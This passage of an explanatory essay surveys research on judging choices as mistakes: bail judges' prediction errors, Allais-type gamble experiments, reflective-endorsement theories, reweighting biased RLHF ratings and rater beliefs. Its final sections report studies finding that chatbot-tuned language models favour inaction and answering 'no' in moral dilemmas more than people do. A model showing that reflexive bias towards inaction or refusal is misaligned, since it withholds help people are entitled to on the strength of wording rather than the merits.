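Even that many cases are too few to compare every type of defendant separately. Reducing each recorded characteristic to two values still produces 134,062 types, with about four cases each in the whole sample. Rambachan therefore trained a model on the defendants whom other judges had released and used it to sort each judge's defendants into ten bands of predicted risk. The model is only moderately accurate. Given one released defendant who missed court and one who appeared, it assigns a higher risk to the one who missed court about 69% of the time. This inaccuracy mostly favours the judges, because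 sorting defendants badly hides mistakes but does not make it look as if judges made them.

Rambachan ran the test under four assumptions about what may matter to a judge. The second column shows how many judges fail at the usual 5% significance level. With 25 judges, one or two could fail by chance, so the third column uses a stricter standard that limits the chance of wrongly failing even one judge to 5%.

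| Characteristics that may affect the judge's aims | Judges who fail | Judges who fail the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 56% | 32% |

The lowest figure in the last column gives Rambachan's headline estimate that at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction mistakes. That is five of the 25 judges. The other 20 may also have made mistakes that this test could not detect.

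More judges fail when they are allowed to care about the type of charge, even though each additional aim gives them another possible justification for their decisions. This is probably because each row sorts the defendants into different bands, and some groupings reveal mistakes that others don't.

For every judge who failed, the largest contradiction involved defendants in the two highest or two lowest bands of predicted risk. Wherever the data were informative, these judges behaved as if the safest and riskiest defendants differed less than they really do. Rambachan gives the example of a decision maker who takes true risks of 80% and 20% to be 67% and 33%. Inattention to the records could explain this underreaction, though Rambachan did not test that explanation.

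If chance decides which judge a defendant gets, lenient and strict judges should see the same kinds of people. The records passed this check for the sample as a whole and for every subgroup except young black defendants, where the differences were small. But when aims could depend on race and age, three quarters of the judges who failed at the 5% level had their largest contradiction among black defendants, so some of those results may be less secure. The results for race and type of charge, which had the most failures, do not have this problem.

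### Who decides what a judge may care about

Rambachan offers three ways to justify an exclusion restriction. The first is to follow earlier research. Studies of medical testing, for example, commonly assume that a doctor's aims are the same for every patient, and that age or symptoms matter only as evidence of disease. Sharing these assumptions makes results comparable, but a convention among economists is poor evidence of what doctors want. A doctor may well hesitate to order a stressful test for a frail patient who probably needs it.

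The second is to appeal to law or morality and exclude anything that should not influence the decision. This has some merit in New York, where the system told judges what to consider. But it also changes what the result means, because a judge who is lenient towards people with chaotic lives may predict their behaviour perfectly and still fail the test. If the law forbids such leniency, the city has a good reason to overrule the judge, but only because the judge disobeyed the law, not because he or she misjudged the risk. Better information about the defendants would not change this judge's decisions, though it might well change those of a judge who had misjudged the risk.

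The third is to repeat the test with different restrictions, as in the four rows of the table, so that the result doesn't depend on a single assumption about judges. Some judges fail the test even in the rows that allow them to be more lenient towards younger defendants or harsher towards people accused of felonies. However, none of the rows allows a judge to care about a defendant's record of arrests or missed court dates for its own sake.

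The rows also don't allow for aims that depend on something missing from the records. In Rambachan's model, a judge may use an impression from the hearing as evidence of risk but not as a reason for mercy. Suppose the 60 people with a bad history whom the judge released all had small children, and the 20 people with a clean history whom the judge jailed had none. A judge who would tolerate a 50% risk to keep a parent at home, but only 25% for anyone else, could have made those choices without misjudging anyone's risk. The test would still report a prediction mistake. A failure therefore shows only that either the judge's beliefs or the researcher's assumption about the judge's aims is wrong.

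This objection is stronger against a single judge than against the overall pattern. To explain the New York results, unrecorded reasons for mercy would have to be common among the riskiest defendants, or unrecorded reasons for severity would have to be common among the safest, and these reasons would have to be strong enough to outweigh large differences in risk. This is possible, since poverty, illness and addiction could all make a person both more likely to miss court and more deserving of sympathy. Researchers could test it by recording these circumstances at the hearing and adding them to the characteristics that may affect a judge's aims.

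Judges might also have been trying to prevent new crimes, even though they were supposed to consider only attendance. Rambachan repeated the analysis with an outcome that counted either a missed court date or a new arrest, and the results were similar. New arrests are a less reliable measure because they depend on the police as well as the defendant. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) explains that people who behave the same way may face different chances of arrest depending on where they live. A program trained on arrests avoids the judges' mistakes but can learn patterns that result from police decisions about where to patrol. Missed court dates are less affected, since the court records them regardless of neighbourhood.

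### Which decisions to hand to the program

In some courts, judges see a program's recommendation and may overrule it. The number of missed court dates that follow is a poor measure of whether they were right to overrule it, because a judge who releases more people will usually see more missed dates. A fairer comparison holds the release rate fixed. If the program recommends releasing 70 of 100 defendants and the judge releases 80, researchers should compare the judge's 80 with the 80 that the program ranks as safest. Equal rates of missed court dates would suggest that the judge only wanted fewer people in jail. A higher rate among the judge's 80 would suggest that the judge is worse than the program at ranking defendants by risk. But a judge who released parents out of mercy would also have a higher rate, so this comparison assumes that a judge's aims affect how many people are released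 and not which ones.

Rambachan also simulated letting a program decide instead of the judges who had failed the test. The simulation counted two bad outcomes, missed court dates and unnecessary jailings, and varied their relative weight. Since nobody knows how the people in jail would have behaved if released, it compared the worst results consistent with the data for each policy.

Letting the program make every decision often improved results, but not always. When an unnecessary jailing was treated as 0.3 to 0.8 times as bad as a missed court date, the program did no better than the judges, and for some weights it did up to 25% worse. Rambachan suggests that in this range the judges' priorities were close to those in the simulation, and that what they learned at hearings mattered more than the program's accuracy. Replacing judges who had passed the test could also make results worse.

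The other policy let the program decide only for defendants at the extremes of predicted risk, where the mistakes had appeared, and left the rest to the judge. It was never worse than the judges' actual decisions under any weights, and was up to 20% better under some. It overrides judges only where there is evidence of an error, and keeps their discretion where the data could reflect an error, good information or a different aim. It gives no weight to a defendant's children, so a city that wanted to keep parents at home would have to add that to the outcomes being weighed before letting the program decide even the extreme cases.

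## Asking people whether their own choices were mistakes

A bail judge who fails Rambachan's test may have misjudged the defendants, or may have cared about something the researcher ruled out. Someone could show the judge the figures and ask which it was. The judge might call the decision a mistake ("I should have released those twenty people") or defend it, which would be some evidence of a different aim. Economists have run similar experiments with gambles.

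Economists usually infer what people prefer from what they choose. If a shopper picks apples instead of oranges, they conclude that the shopper prefers apples. Claiming that the shopper actually likes oranges more "sounds crazy", as one researcher put it in an article from Caltech, but it sounds less crazy when the shopper says it.

### The gambles that divided Allais and Savage

The Allais paradox comes from two choices that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s. A common version uses a lottery with 100 numbered tickets.

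| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Option B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Option C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Option D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A over B because A makes them rich for certain. They also choose D over C, because the chances of winning are nearly equal and D's prize is much larger. But tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A and B, and the same under C and D. Without those tickets, the two choices are identical. The American statistician Leonard Savage held that an outcome shared by both options should not influence the choice between them, so anyone who picks A should also pick C.

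Expected utility theory, in which people weight the value of each outcome by its probability, leads to the same conclusion. Let a be the value of $1 million to the person and b the value of $5 million, and let winning nothing have a value of 0. Choosing A over B means a > 0.10b + 0.89a, or 0.11a > 0.10b. Choosing D over C means 0.10b > 0.11a, and no values of a and b satisfy both inequalities.

Savage himself first made the usual choices. After thinking about the conflict, he changed one of them and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais saw no error, because he thought a prudent person could reasonably give great weight to certainty. According to Mongin (2019), Allais wanted to find out what is rational by observing what rational people choose in experiments. He picked mainly decision theorists, and Mongin doubts that a reputation as a theorist is a good sign of rationality.

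### Arguments from both sides

Kenneth MacCrimmon (1968) had participants reflect on their choices as part of the experiment. Business executives made several choices, including a version of Allais's, and then read two written answers with reasons, one following Savage's rule and one breaking it. MacCrimmon then interviewed them, and their views moved towards the rule during the interviews. Mongin explains that a participant may take a remark as an argument when the interviewer meant it only as a clarification.

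Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky therefore replaced the interview with another round of choices in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), the study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite. Few of the 29 participants changed their answers to Allais's questions after reading an argument for the other side. The sample was small and the prizes were imaginary, but Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) report in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* that people also often stood by such choices in later experiments with real prizes.

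In a second experiment, Slovic and Tversky had people read the arguments for both sides before choosing. Most participants followed Savage's rule in the Allais problem, yet participants rated the argument against the rule as more compelling. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) call these results puzzling in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*. An assistant that learned from the participants' choices would have applied the rule for them, while one that learned from their ratings would have ignored it.

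### Choosing the rule before the gamble

People may give in to an experimenter's argument out of embarrassment. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to avoid this by confronting people with rules they had chosen themselves. They define a mistake as a violation of a rule that a person would not maintain after understanding the rule and its implications for their choices.

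The main experiment had 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. They first saw six rules, illustrated with coloured circles that stood for unspecified gambles. One rule was transitivity, under which someone who picks X over Y and Y over Z should pick X over Z. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it make a choice for them or to choose for themselves. Any of these decisions could determine their pay, so endorsing a rule they disliked could cost them money. To identify people who would endorse anything, Nielsen and Rehbeck added a reversed version of every rule, such as one that picks Z over X.

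Participants then made 33 choices between gambles. The researchers took these choices from earlier studies because people often break the rules when making them. In the last stage, each participant saw every conflict, with the rule next to the choices that broke it. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither.

About 85% of participants endorsed each rule, and about 10% endorsed the reversed versions. Endorsing a rule did not help people follow it. Participants who had endorsed a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not endorsed it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The table shows what people did about the conflicts.

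| Rule | Conflicts | Changed the choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same way when the same question returns | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Removing an option you did not pick changes nothing | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Changing an outcome that both options share changes nothing | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Mixing the same gamble into both options changes nothing | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
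| Pick the gamble with the better chance of reaching every amount | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Reversed rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

(In the remaining cases, people did both or made changes that still broke the rule.)

When people resolved a conflict, they sided with the rule about four times in five. The fourth row is the rule that Allais's gambles lead people to break. Nobody dropped it, but it produced only 22 conflicts, and people left 41% of those unresolved. The rule about better chances had the most support, with 90% of participants endorsing it, yet people corrected only 29% of their violations. Nielsen and Rehbeck cannot tell whether people who left violations uncorrected wanted to keep their choices or did not see how the rule applied.

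The last row is a reason to be cautious about the 47%. In a fifth of the conflicts with a reversed rule, people changed their gambles to fit a rule that hardly anyone would defend. Evidently, some people change their choices to match whatever rule they have endorsed. This tendency probably explains only part of the result, because participants who had endorsed both versions of a rule still changed their choices more often to fit the ordinary version (40%) than the reversed one (19%).

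The warning is more serious for a follow-up study with 500 people online, which tested only the rule about mixing in the same gamble, and its reverse. When people's choices conflicted with a rule, they changed the choices to fit it 31% of the time, whether the rule was the ordinary one or the reversed one. For this rule and these participants, a revised choice is therefore poor evidence that the first one was a mistake. The follow-up also gives little support to the idea that careful thinkers come to accept the rule. People with below-average scores on a test of reflective reasoning changed their gambles about twice as often as they dropped the rule (36% against 17%), while those with above-average scores did each about equally often (27% against 30%).

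### Two descriptions of one investment

Benjamin and colleagues asked 596 Cornell University students to make imaginary investments for retirement, and described the same investments in several ways. For example, one description had a 50% chance followed by another 50% chance, and another gave the combined chance of 25%. Participants first chose under each description separately. Later they saw two of their choices together and, without ever being given a rule, said whether the situations were different enough to justify different answers. If they said no, they could choose again.

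About half of these screens showed choices that already agreed. If people change their answers just because someone invites them to, they should have changed these too. The 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later changed 1.9% of the choices that agreed and revised 46.0% of the conflicting ones so that they agreed. Their conflicts fell from 22.4% of the possible number at the start of the first session to 8.4% at the end of the second.

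One kind of conflict did not decline. Some people chose differently at age 50 depending on whether they had turned down a safe investment at 35, although their options at 50 were the same. This happened in 13.9% of possible cases at the start and 14.2% at the end. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that, for some people, the option they gave up may be a legitimate reason to choose differently. Letting people revise their choices can therefore support keeping a human pattern that the standard theory treats as a bias.

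The researchers also asked people why they had revised their choices. In 46% of cases the answer was "I made a mistake when I first chose", and in 38% it was "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want". Benjamin and colleagues treat both answers as support for the rule, because they think the questions helped people understand their own preferences. But taken literally, the second answer means the first choice was right at the time and the experiment changed what the person wanted.

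If reflection leads people towards stable preferences, their choices in the two sessions should agree more after revision than before it. Agreement did rise, but only from 68.1% to 72.2%, and more than a quarter of the choices still differed between sessions.

### When people break a rule to avoid regret

Herweg and colleagues suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck's method made the rules look more appealing than they are. An ordinary rule seems attractive beside an absurd one, and nothing on the screen gave people a reason to break it. Regret is one such reason, as this pair of gambles from their own experiment shows.

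| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Gamble 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles have a 20% chance of paying €30, but Gamble 1 has a 62% chance of paying at least €9 and Gamble 2 only 58%. The rule about better chances favours Gamble 1, which pays 36 cents more on average. However, someone who picks Gamble 1 has a 20% chance of getting nothing and knowing that Gamble 2 would have paid €30. In an earlier experiment with prizes a third as large, 42% of 90 people chose Gamble 2.

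A person who thinks Gamble 2 has the better odds has made an error, but one who gives up 36 cents to avoid the worst regret may be acting on a preference that a designer who counted only money would miss.

Herweg and colleagues dropped the reversed rules and showed the gambles so that people could compare what each would pay in the same event. They let participants reconsider all the choices a rule applied to at once, including those that did not conflict with it. They classed a violation as a mistake if the person changed the choices to fit the rule and endorsed it in the end, and as intentional if the person kept breaking the rule and ended up not endorsing it.

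About 70% of the violations that could be classified clearly were intentional, and 30% were mistakes. About half of the participants could also be classified. Of these, 24% never broke a rule, 24% broke rules only by mistake, and 52% broke at least one intentionally. Intentional violations were significantly more common than mistakes for every rule except the one about better chances.

The two experiments conflict less than these figures suggest. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had endorsed a rule, while Herweg and colleagues also counted people who had rejected it from the start. Herweg and colleagues tested four rules instead of six, and changed so much else that nobody can tell which change mattered most. Still, a designer could conclude either that most violations are errors or that most are intentional, depending on which experiment they copied.

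### A mistake as something the person would correct

These experiments rely on an idea often called reflective endorsement. A choice counts as a mistake if the person would correct it when informed and thinking clearly, and as what they want if they would stand by it. Several theories build on this idea, and each would require a machine to compute something different.

In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein propose steering people towards choices that make them better off "as judged by themselves". One of their examples is a cafeteria where the order of the food affects what customers take. A machine that followed this proposal would predict how each customer would later judge their lunch under every possible arrangement, then choose the arrangement that customers would rate highest. Its designer would have to decide at what point a customer's judgement counts, since someone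 may be glad they took the cake while eating it but regret it a month later.

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2009) rely on choices without trying to work out what lies behind them. Their theory belongs to behavioural welfare economics, which asks what is good for people whose choices are inconsistent. They separate the options from the circumstances of the choice, such as the order of the food. Fruit is better than cake for a customer if

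the customer never chooses cake when fruit is available, in any circumstances that count.

A machine would check this for every pair of options. If the customer takes fruit in nine arrangements and cake in the tenth, the machine has no grounds for ranking either above the other. It can rank them only if someone excludes the tenth arrangement, for example because the fruit was hidden behind a pillar. Bernheim and Rangel allow such exclusions when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. The normative assumption lies in deciding which circumstances to exclude.

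Philosophers have proposed a more demanding test. On Peter Railton's account (1986), what is good for a person is what an ideal adviser would want for them, where the adviser is the same person with full and vivid knowledge of their situation and no errors of reasoning. The test considers what the adviser would want for the actual person, not for themselves. An adviser who knew every language would have no use for a dictionary, but could still want their ordinary self to buy one. To apply this test, a machine would have to simulate the adviser and ask what they want for the person as they are now.

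Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, extended the idea to all of humanity in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a very powerful AI should do what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up closer together. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agree and hold back where they conflict. In his simplest example, a person asks for box A because they believe it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving them box B requires correcting one belief. If they were more the person they wished they were, their aims could change too, and the AI would have to predict this for everyone.

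### Is there a rational person inside?

In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden reject the way much of behavioural welfare economics treats a human being, as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. The economist tries to remove the shell's effects and recover what the inner agent wants. But psychology offers no evidence that such an agent exists, or that a person who made no errors would have consistent preferences.

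Suppose a cafeteria customer takes whichever dessert comes first, even though they know exactly how the cake and the fruit taste and how each will affect their health, and have made no error of logic. More information or better reasoning would correct nothing, so there is no reason to expect either to make the customer choose the same dessert every time. If an economist says the customer "really" prefers fruit, that preference comes from the economist.

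Savage's correction has a similar gap. Someone who chose A and D can satisfy his rule by switching from D to C, as he did, or from A to B. The rule requires consistency but does not determine which choice was the mistake. Some people in Benjamin and colleagues' experiment said that the questions had changed what they wanted, which also fits this criticism better than the idea of a hidden preference.

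Defenders of reflective endorsement can keep the test without assuming an inner agent. Bernheim and Rangel's method uses only choices and a decision about which of them count. Benjamin and colleagues quote the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who describes a purified preference as an account of "what matters most to this flesh-and-blood individual" that the person can affirm or dispute. On this view, Savage's revised choice has authority because he accepted it after seeing the conflict, whether or not he had preferred it all along.

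This is a good answer, but if reflection partly creates a preference, whoever designs the questions helps create it. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's main experiment, people left 31% of conflicts unresolved the first time a rule came up for revision and 40% the last time, a difference that could be chance. In a version where people had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, the figure rose from 33% to 65%, probably because they faced more revisions and grew tired. Wording may matter too. Benjamin and colleagues told participants that "in one question you chose" one option, "but in another question" the other. They concede that "but" hints at an error and recommend "and" instead.

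A designer can reduce this influence by having one questioner argue for the rule and another argue against it, in random order. If people correct a choice regardless of who asks and which argument comes first, the questioner is unlikely to be the cause. If they side with whichever argument they read last, their answer isn't stable, and the machine should not treat either version as what they want.

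### An adviser too unlike the person

Ideal advisers avoid fatigue and leading questions, but the philosophers David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) doubt that anyone could become fully informed and still speak for the person they used to be. To compare a quiet life with an adventurous one, the adviser would need to know what each is like from the inside. But what many lives are like depends partly on not knowing the others, so someone who remembered all of them could hardly see any one as the person living it does. The order in which the adviser experienced them would matter too, since a quiet life may seem dull right after an adventurous one.

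Sobel adds that some people would rather die than live with severe brain damage. A version of a person with vastly greater knowledge and mental powers might see that person's ordinary life the same way, and advise that it end. The person would have no reason to accept this advice, even though the adviser met every condition of the theory.

One reply is to idealise less. The machine could correct only errors that the person would recognise now, such as the wrong belief about the diamond, and ask for approval before going further. Each version of the person would then resemble the one before. But many small corrections can add up to a large change, and the original person might not have approved of the result even if each version approved the next correction.

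Correcting only some of a person's errors is risky, because removing one error can make another worse. Someone who overestimates a danger and also enjoys taking risks may behave sensibly until a machine corrects the overestimate. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that their participants did not reach ideal conditions, and that moving closer to those conditions does not necessarily bring choices closer to what people would want under them. They found no sign that the effect of revision reversed as it continued, but the choices had still not settled after eight rounds.

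### Acting on a correction

If a person corrects a choice, can explain the mistake and makes the same correction weeks later without prompting, a designer has a strong case for treating the first choice as an error. The students changed 46% of their conflicting choices and almost none of the others, but some people kept breaking rules after seeing the alternative. It is therefore hard to argue either that every choice expresses a preference or that every departure from expected utility theory is an error. These results don't show how often people make such errors, or prefer to break the rules, outside the laboratory, particularly because Nielsen and Rehbeck chose gambles that were likely to produce violations.

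The 37% of conflicts that Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants left unresolved are harder to act on. The participants still endorsed the rule and still wanted the gamble that broke it. They may have been tired, or accepted the rule in general but wanted an exception. A machine that followed either the rule or the choice would disregard the other. Unless it has to act at once, it can show the person the conflict and let them decide.

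Even the clear cases depend on the normative assumption that a person's later, informed judgement should overrule the earlier one. Someone who regrets a dessert the next morning may know more about the calories but no longer remember how much they enjoyed the evening.

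## Filtering biased ratings of language models, and the dispute over omission bias

Companies that train language models collect too many ratings to ask each rater which choices were mistakes. A program can instead estimate which ratings a bias has distorted and give them less weight. This method worked well in a test where every question had a correct answer. It is harder to apply when people disagree about whether a pattern is an error, as they do about the common view that causing harm is worse than allowing it.

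### How ratings train a language model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score r. They usually assume that raters choose Boltzmann-rationally with one fixed β, and they adjust the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write responses that score highly.

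The last step can make a common mistake nearly universal. Suppose three out of four raters prefer a biased answer to a sound one. With β = 1, the reward model fits this split best if it scores the biased answer higher by log(3), or about 1.1. A language model trained to maximise this score will hardly ever give the sound answer, whereas one that imitated the raters would give it a quarter of the time.

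### Giving suspect ratings less weight

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* replaces the fixed β with a separate value for each rating. Another language model, the judge, estimates the probability D that the rating reflects a cognitive bias. The rating's weight is then

β = logistic(k·(θ − D))

In this formula, logistic(x) means 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), θ is the value of D at which the weight is one half, and k sets how sharply the weight falls around that point. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a rating with D = 0.1 gets a weight of logistic(4), which is about 0.98, and a rating with D = 0.9 gets logistic(−4), which is about 0.018. At the start of training, when both responses have about the same score, each rating changes the scores in proportion to its weight. One sound rating therefore counts about 55 times as much as one biased rating, and about 18 times as much as three biased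 ratings combined.

In their main experiment, the researchers used much sharper settings, k = 30 and θ = 0.4. A rating with D = 0.3 then keeps 95% of its weight and one with D = 0.5 keeps 5%, so the formula comes close to simply keeping or discarding each rating.

The judge assesses the response that the rater chose as well as the question. This matters in cases like the Linda problem (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983). People read that Linda is outspoken, studied philosophy and cares about discrimination, then say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people pick the second, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A rater who answers correctly has resisted the bias, so it would be a waste to discard the rating just because the question tends to trigger that bias. In a small test with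 21 questions, weights based on the chosen response produced 54.6% correct answers, compared with 9.4% for weights based only on the question and 9.9% for fixed weights.

### Results on questions with correct answers

The main experiment used about 29,000 multiple-choice questions covering 29 biases. For each question, the researchers kept only the least biased answer, which they treated as correct, and the most biased one. They simulated human ratings by marking the biased answer as preferred in a fixed share of cases.

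| Biased ratings for each sound one | Correct answers, fixed weights | Correct answers, judge's weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before this training, the language model answered 42.4% of the questions correctly. When biased ratings outnumbered sound ones three to one, training with fixed weights reduced its accuracy to nearly zero, while training with the judge's weights raised it to 67.6%.

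The average combines very different results for different biases. For 21 of them, the judge identified the biased answer more than 85% of the time, and the trained model then scored over 80 percentage points higher than with fixed weights. For four others, the judge was right less than 55% of the time, close to guessing, and the gain was at most one percentage point.

The judge also needed some human help. The researchers chose k and θ using questions with known answers. They also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the biases for which the judge tended to mistake the sound answer for the biased one, and reversed its verdicts on those. Reversal makes a reliably wrong judge as useful as a reliably right one, but it requires knowing which kind the judge is. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer has the same difficulty telling a reward function from its opposite.

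They acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences may be paternalistic. They defend the approach by saying that they reinterpret ratings only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This defence is convincing for the Linda problem, since raters presumably want to get the probability right. It is less convincing for choices between gambles, where Herweg and colleagues found that most people's violations of the standard rules were intentional.

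### Raters who misjudge the machine

Raters with sound judgement and sensible values can still give misleading ratings if they are wrong about what the trained system will be able to do. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. Suppose avoiding a fall is worth 100 times as much as the time saved. The short road is then better if the car falls less than once in 100 trips. A rater who expects one fall in 1,000 trips will prefer the cliff road, and a rater who expects one in 20 will prefer the detour, even though they agree on the value of time and safety. If the first rater is wrong and the car falls more than once in 100 trips, it will learn from the ratings to take the worse road.

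Dandekar and colleagues prove a limit on the damage:

J(actual beliefs) ≥ J(ideal beliefs) − δ / (1 − γ)

J is the trained agent's expected total reward. The ideal beliefs are those whose ratings produce the best agent that training can achieve, and δ is the difference between the rater's estimate of an action's worth and the ideal estimate. The discount factor γ sets how much value a reward loses with each step of delay. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.5, the agent loses at most 5 in expected total reward. The proof assumes that raters compare single steps, that their ratings contain no random noise, and that the agent learns a separate action for every situation.

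The researchers tested this with simulated agents that moved at random in a fixed share of their steps. An agent with no random moves averaged a reward of 7.92 when the raters knew this, but 1.71 when they believed that 30% of its moves were random, so misplaced distrust can also lower reward. Accurate beliefs gave the best result for three of the four kinds of agent. The exception was an agent with 10% random moves, which did better when the raters thought it was perfect (3.11 against 1.47).

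In one study, one group watched a simulated car drive well and another watched it drift across lanes and crash. Both groups then rated pairs of videos of legal driving, one faster and one more cautious. Each group had 46 people after the researchers removed inattentive participants and balanced the groups. Those who had seen the crash favoured the cautious videos more. The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from a third group that had seen no video beforehand. The analysis used only the ratings that people gave with extreme confidence.

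A filter for known biases would probably miss this problem, because raters who think the car drives badly have good reason to choose cautious driving. Dandekar and colleagues suggest showing raters typical footage of the system's current behaviour, but warn that a company could steer the ratings by selecting the footage.

### Omission bias in people and language models

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by action more harshly than equal harm caused by inaction. For example, a parent might refuse a vaccine that kills one child in 100,000 even though the disease it prevents kills two in 100,000.

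*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared how 285 people from a representative American sample and four language models responded to 22 dilemmas. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, which newer models have since replaced. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that 13 of the 22 were moral dilemmas, on subjects such as assisted suicide and whistleblowing, and nine set a person's own interest against the group's, as in deciding whether to save water in a drought. In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Cheung and colleagues found the same in two further studies, with 474 and 491 people, the second of which used everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

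404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, in questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models chose it about half the time when it required action and 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing.

The models also tended to answer "no" regardless of what it meant. When the researchers reversed a question so that "yes" and "no" swapped meanings, people's answers shifted by 4.6 percentage points on average and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7 points. This is an error under any moral theory, because the word used to approve of an action has no bearing on whether the action is right.

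Designers can also avoid much of this bias without taking a moral position. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten more recent models on 20 dilemmas and separated the effects of the answer word, the order of the printed options and the verdict itself. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the bias was −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1. The word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this and the order for −0.21. Huang then let the models answer in their own words and had two other models classify the answers. The two agreed 99.3% of the time.

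To find where both biases came from, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama. Only the chatbot version showed both strongly. The other two were the original, which had only learned to predict text, and a version trained further on data from psychology experiments. Maier told Dolan that the biases came from training the model to behave as the company and its users thought a chatbot should. Training the model to maximise its ratings could have exaggerated the raters' preferences. If 60% of raters prefer the more cautious of two answers, a model trained for the highest score may give the cautious answer nearly every time. Cheung and colleagues did not test this explanation, and other steps in chatbot training could be responsible.

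### One injured deer, two questions

A model's recommendation to do nothing may reflect a preference for the outcome rather than omission bias. To check for this, *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) poses each dilemma in two versions. In one example, a driver has hit a deer, leaving it suffering on the road, and a friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely.

| Situation | Question | Result of answering "no" |
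|---|---|---|
| The friend is waiting for the driver's word | Will you have your friend kill the deer? | The deer goes on suffering |
| The friend is about to kill the deer | Will you stop your friend? | The deer dies quickly |

Lee and colleagues count omission bias only if a model answers "no" both times. Across 218 dilemmas, eight models did so between 6% and 55% of the time. In all three model families tested at two sizes, the larger model did so less often (11% against 49% for Llama 3.1). The model with the lowest rate, Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered "yes" both times in 23% of the dilemmas, so it had partly replaced a preference for inaction with a preference for intervening.

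Answering "no" twice is inconsistent only if nothing matters except what happens to the deer. Someone might think it wrong to order a killing but not their place to stop a friend who has decided on one. The benchmark makes little allowance for this view. To choose the dilemmas, Lee and colleagues had a language model answer as a follower of each of five ethical theories, and kept the dilemmas on which the theories disagreed. They counted a theory as consistently applied only if the model's answers favoured the same outcome in both versions of a dilemma. A simulated Kantian who declined to intervene both times therefore counted as inconsistent, although many Kantians would accept the distinction behind those answers. Lee and colleagues do state that their measure does not imply that action or inaction is morally better.

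### Why some call it an error and others a moral distinction

Consequentialists judge actions only by their results, so for them a death is equally bad whether someone caused it or let it happen. James Rachels (1975) argued for this equivalence using the example of two men who will each inherit money if a young cousin dies. Smith drowns the child in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but the child slips, hits his head and drowns while Jones watches. Jones seems no better than Smith, and Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die has no moral importance in itself.

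Philippa Foot, writing in the 1980s, described rescuers hurrying to save five people from the tide. In one version, they drive past a single person who will die without their help. In another, that person is trapped on the road, and the rescuers can reach the five only by running them over. One person dies and five live in both versions, but Foot thought it permissible to drive past the person and impermissible to run them over. Warren Quinn (1989) supported such judgements by arguing that people's lives and bodies are their own, and would not be if others were allowed to destroy them whenever this did more good overall.

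The two pairs of cases do not cancel out because, as Shelly Kagan (1988) pointed out, a factor can matter in one setting and make no difference in another. A single pair like Smith and Jones therefore cannot show that the factor never matters. Both men also wanted a child dead for money, which may be so bad that any further difference between them is hard to notice.

Quinn's reason also doesn't cover everything psychologists call omission bias. When a parent refuses the vaccine, the same child faces both risks, and nobody is sacrificed for anyone else. Someone who agrees with Foot about the rescuers can therefore still think the parent is mistaken. The parent may also doubt the published risks, which would make the refusal a matter of belief. Lee and colleagues mention an adviser who would let a scheduled operation go ahead but would not arrange the same operation for the same patient. They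 treat this as bias, but the adviser might reasonably take the schedule as a sign that a doctor had examined the patient and thought the operation necessary.

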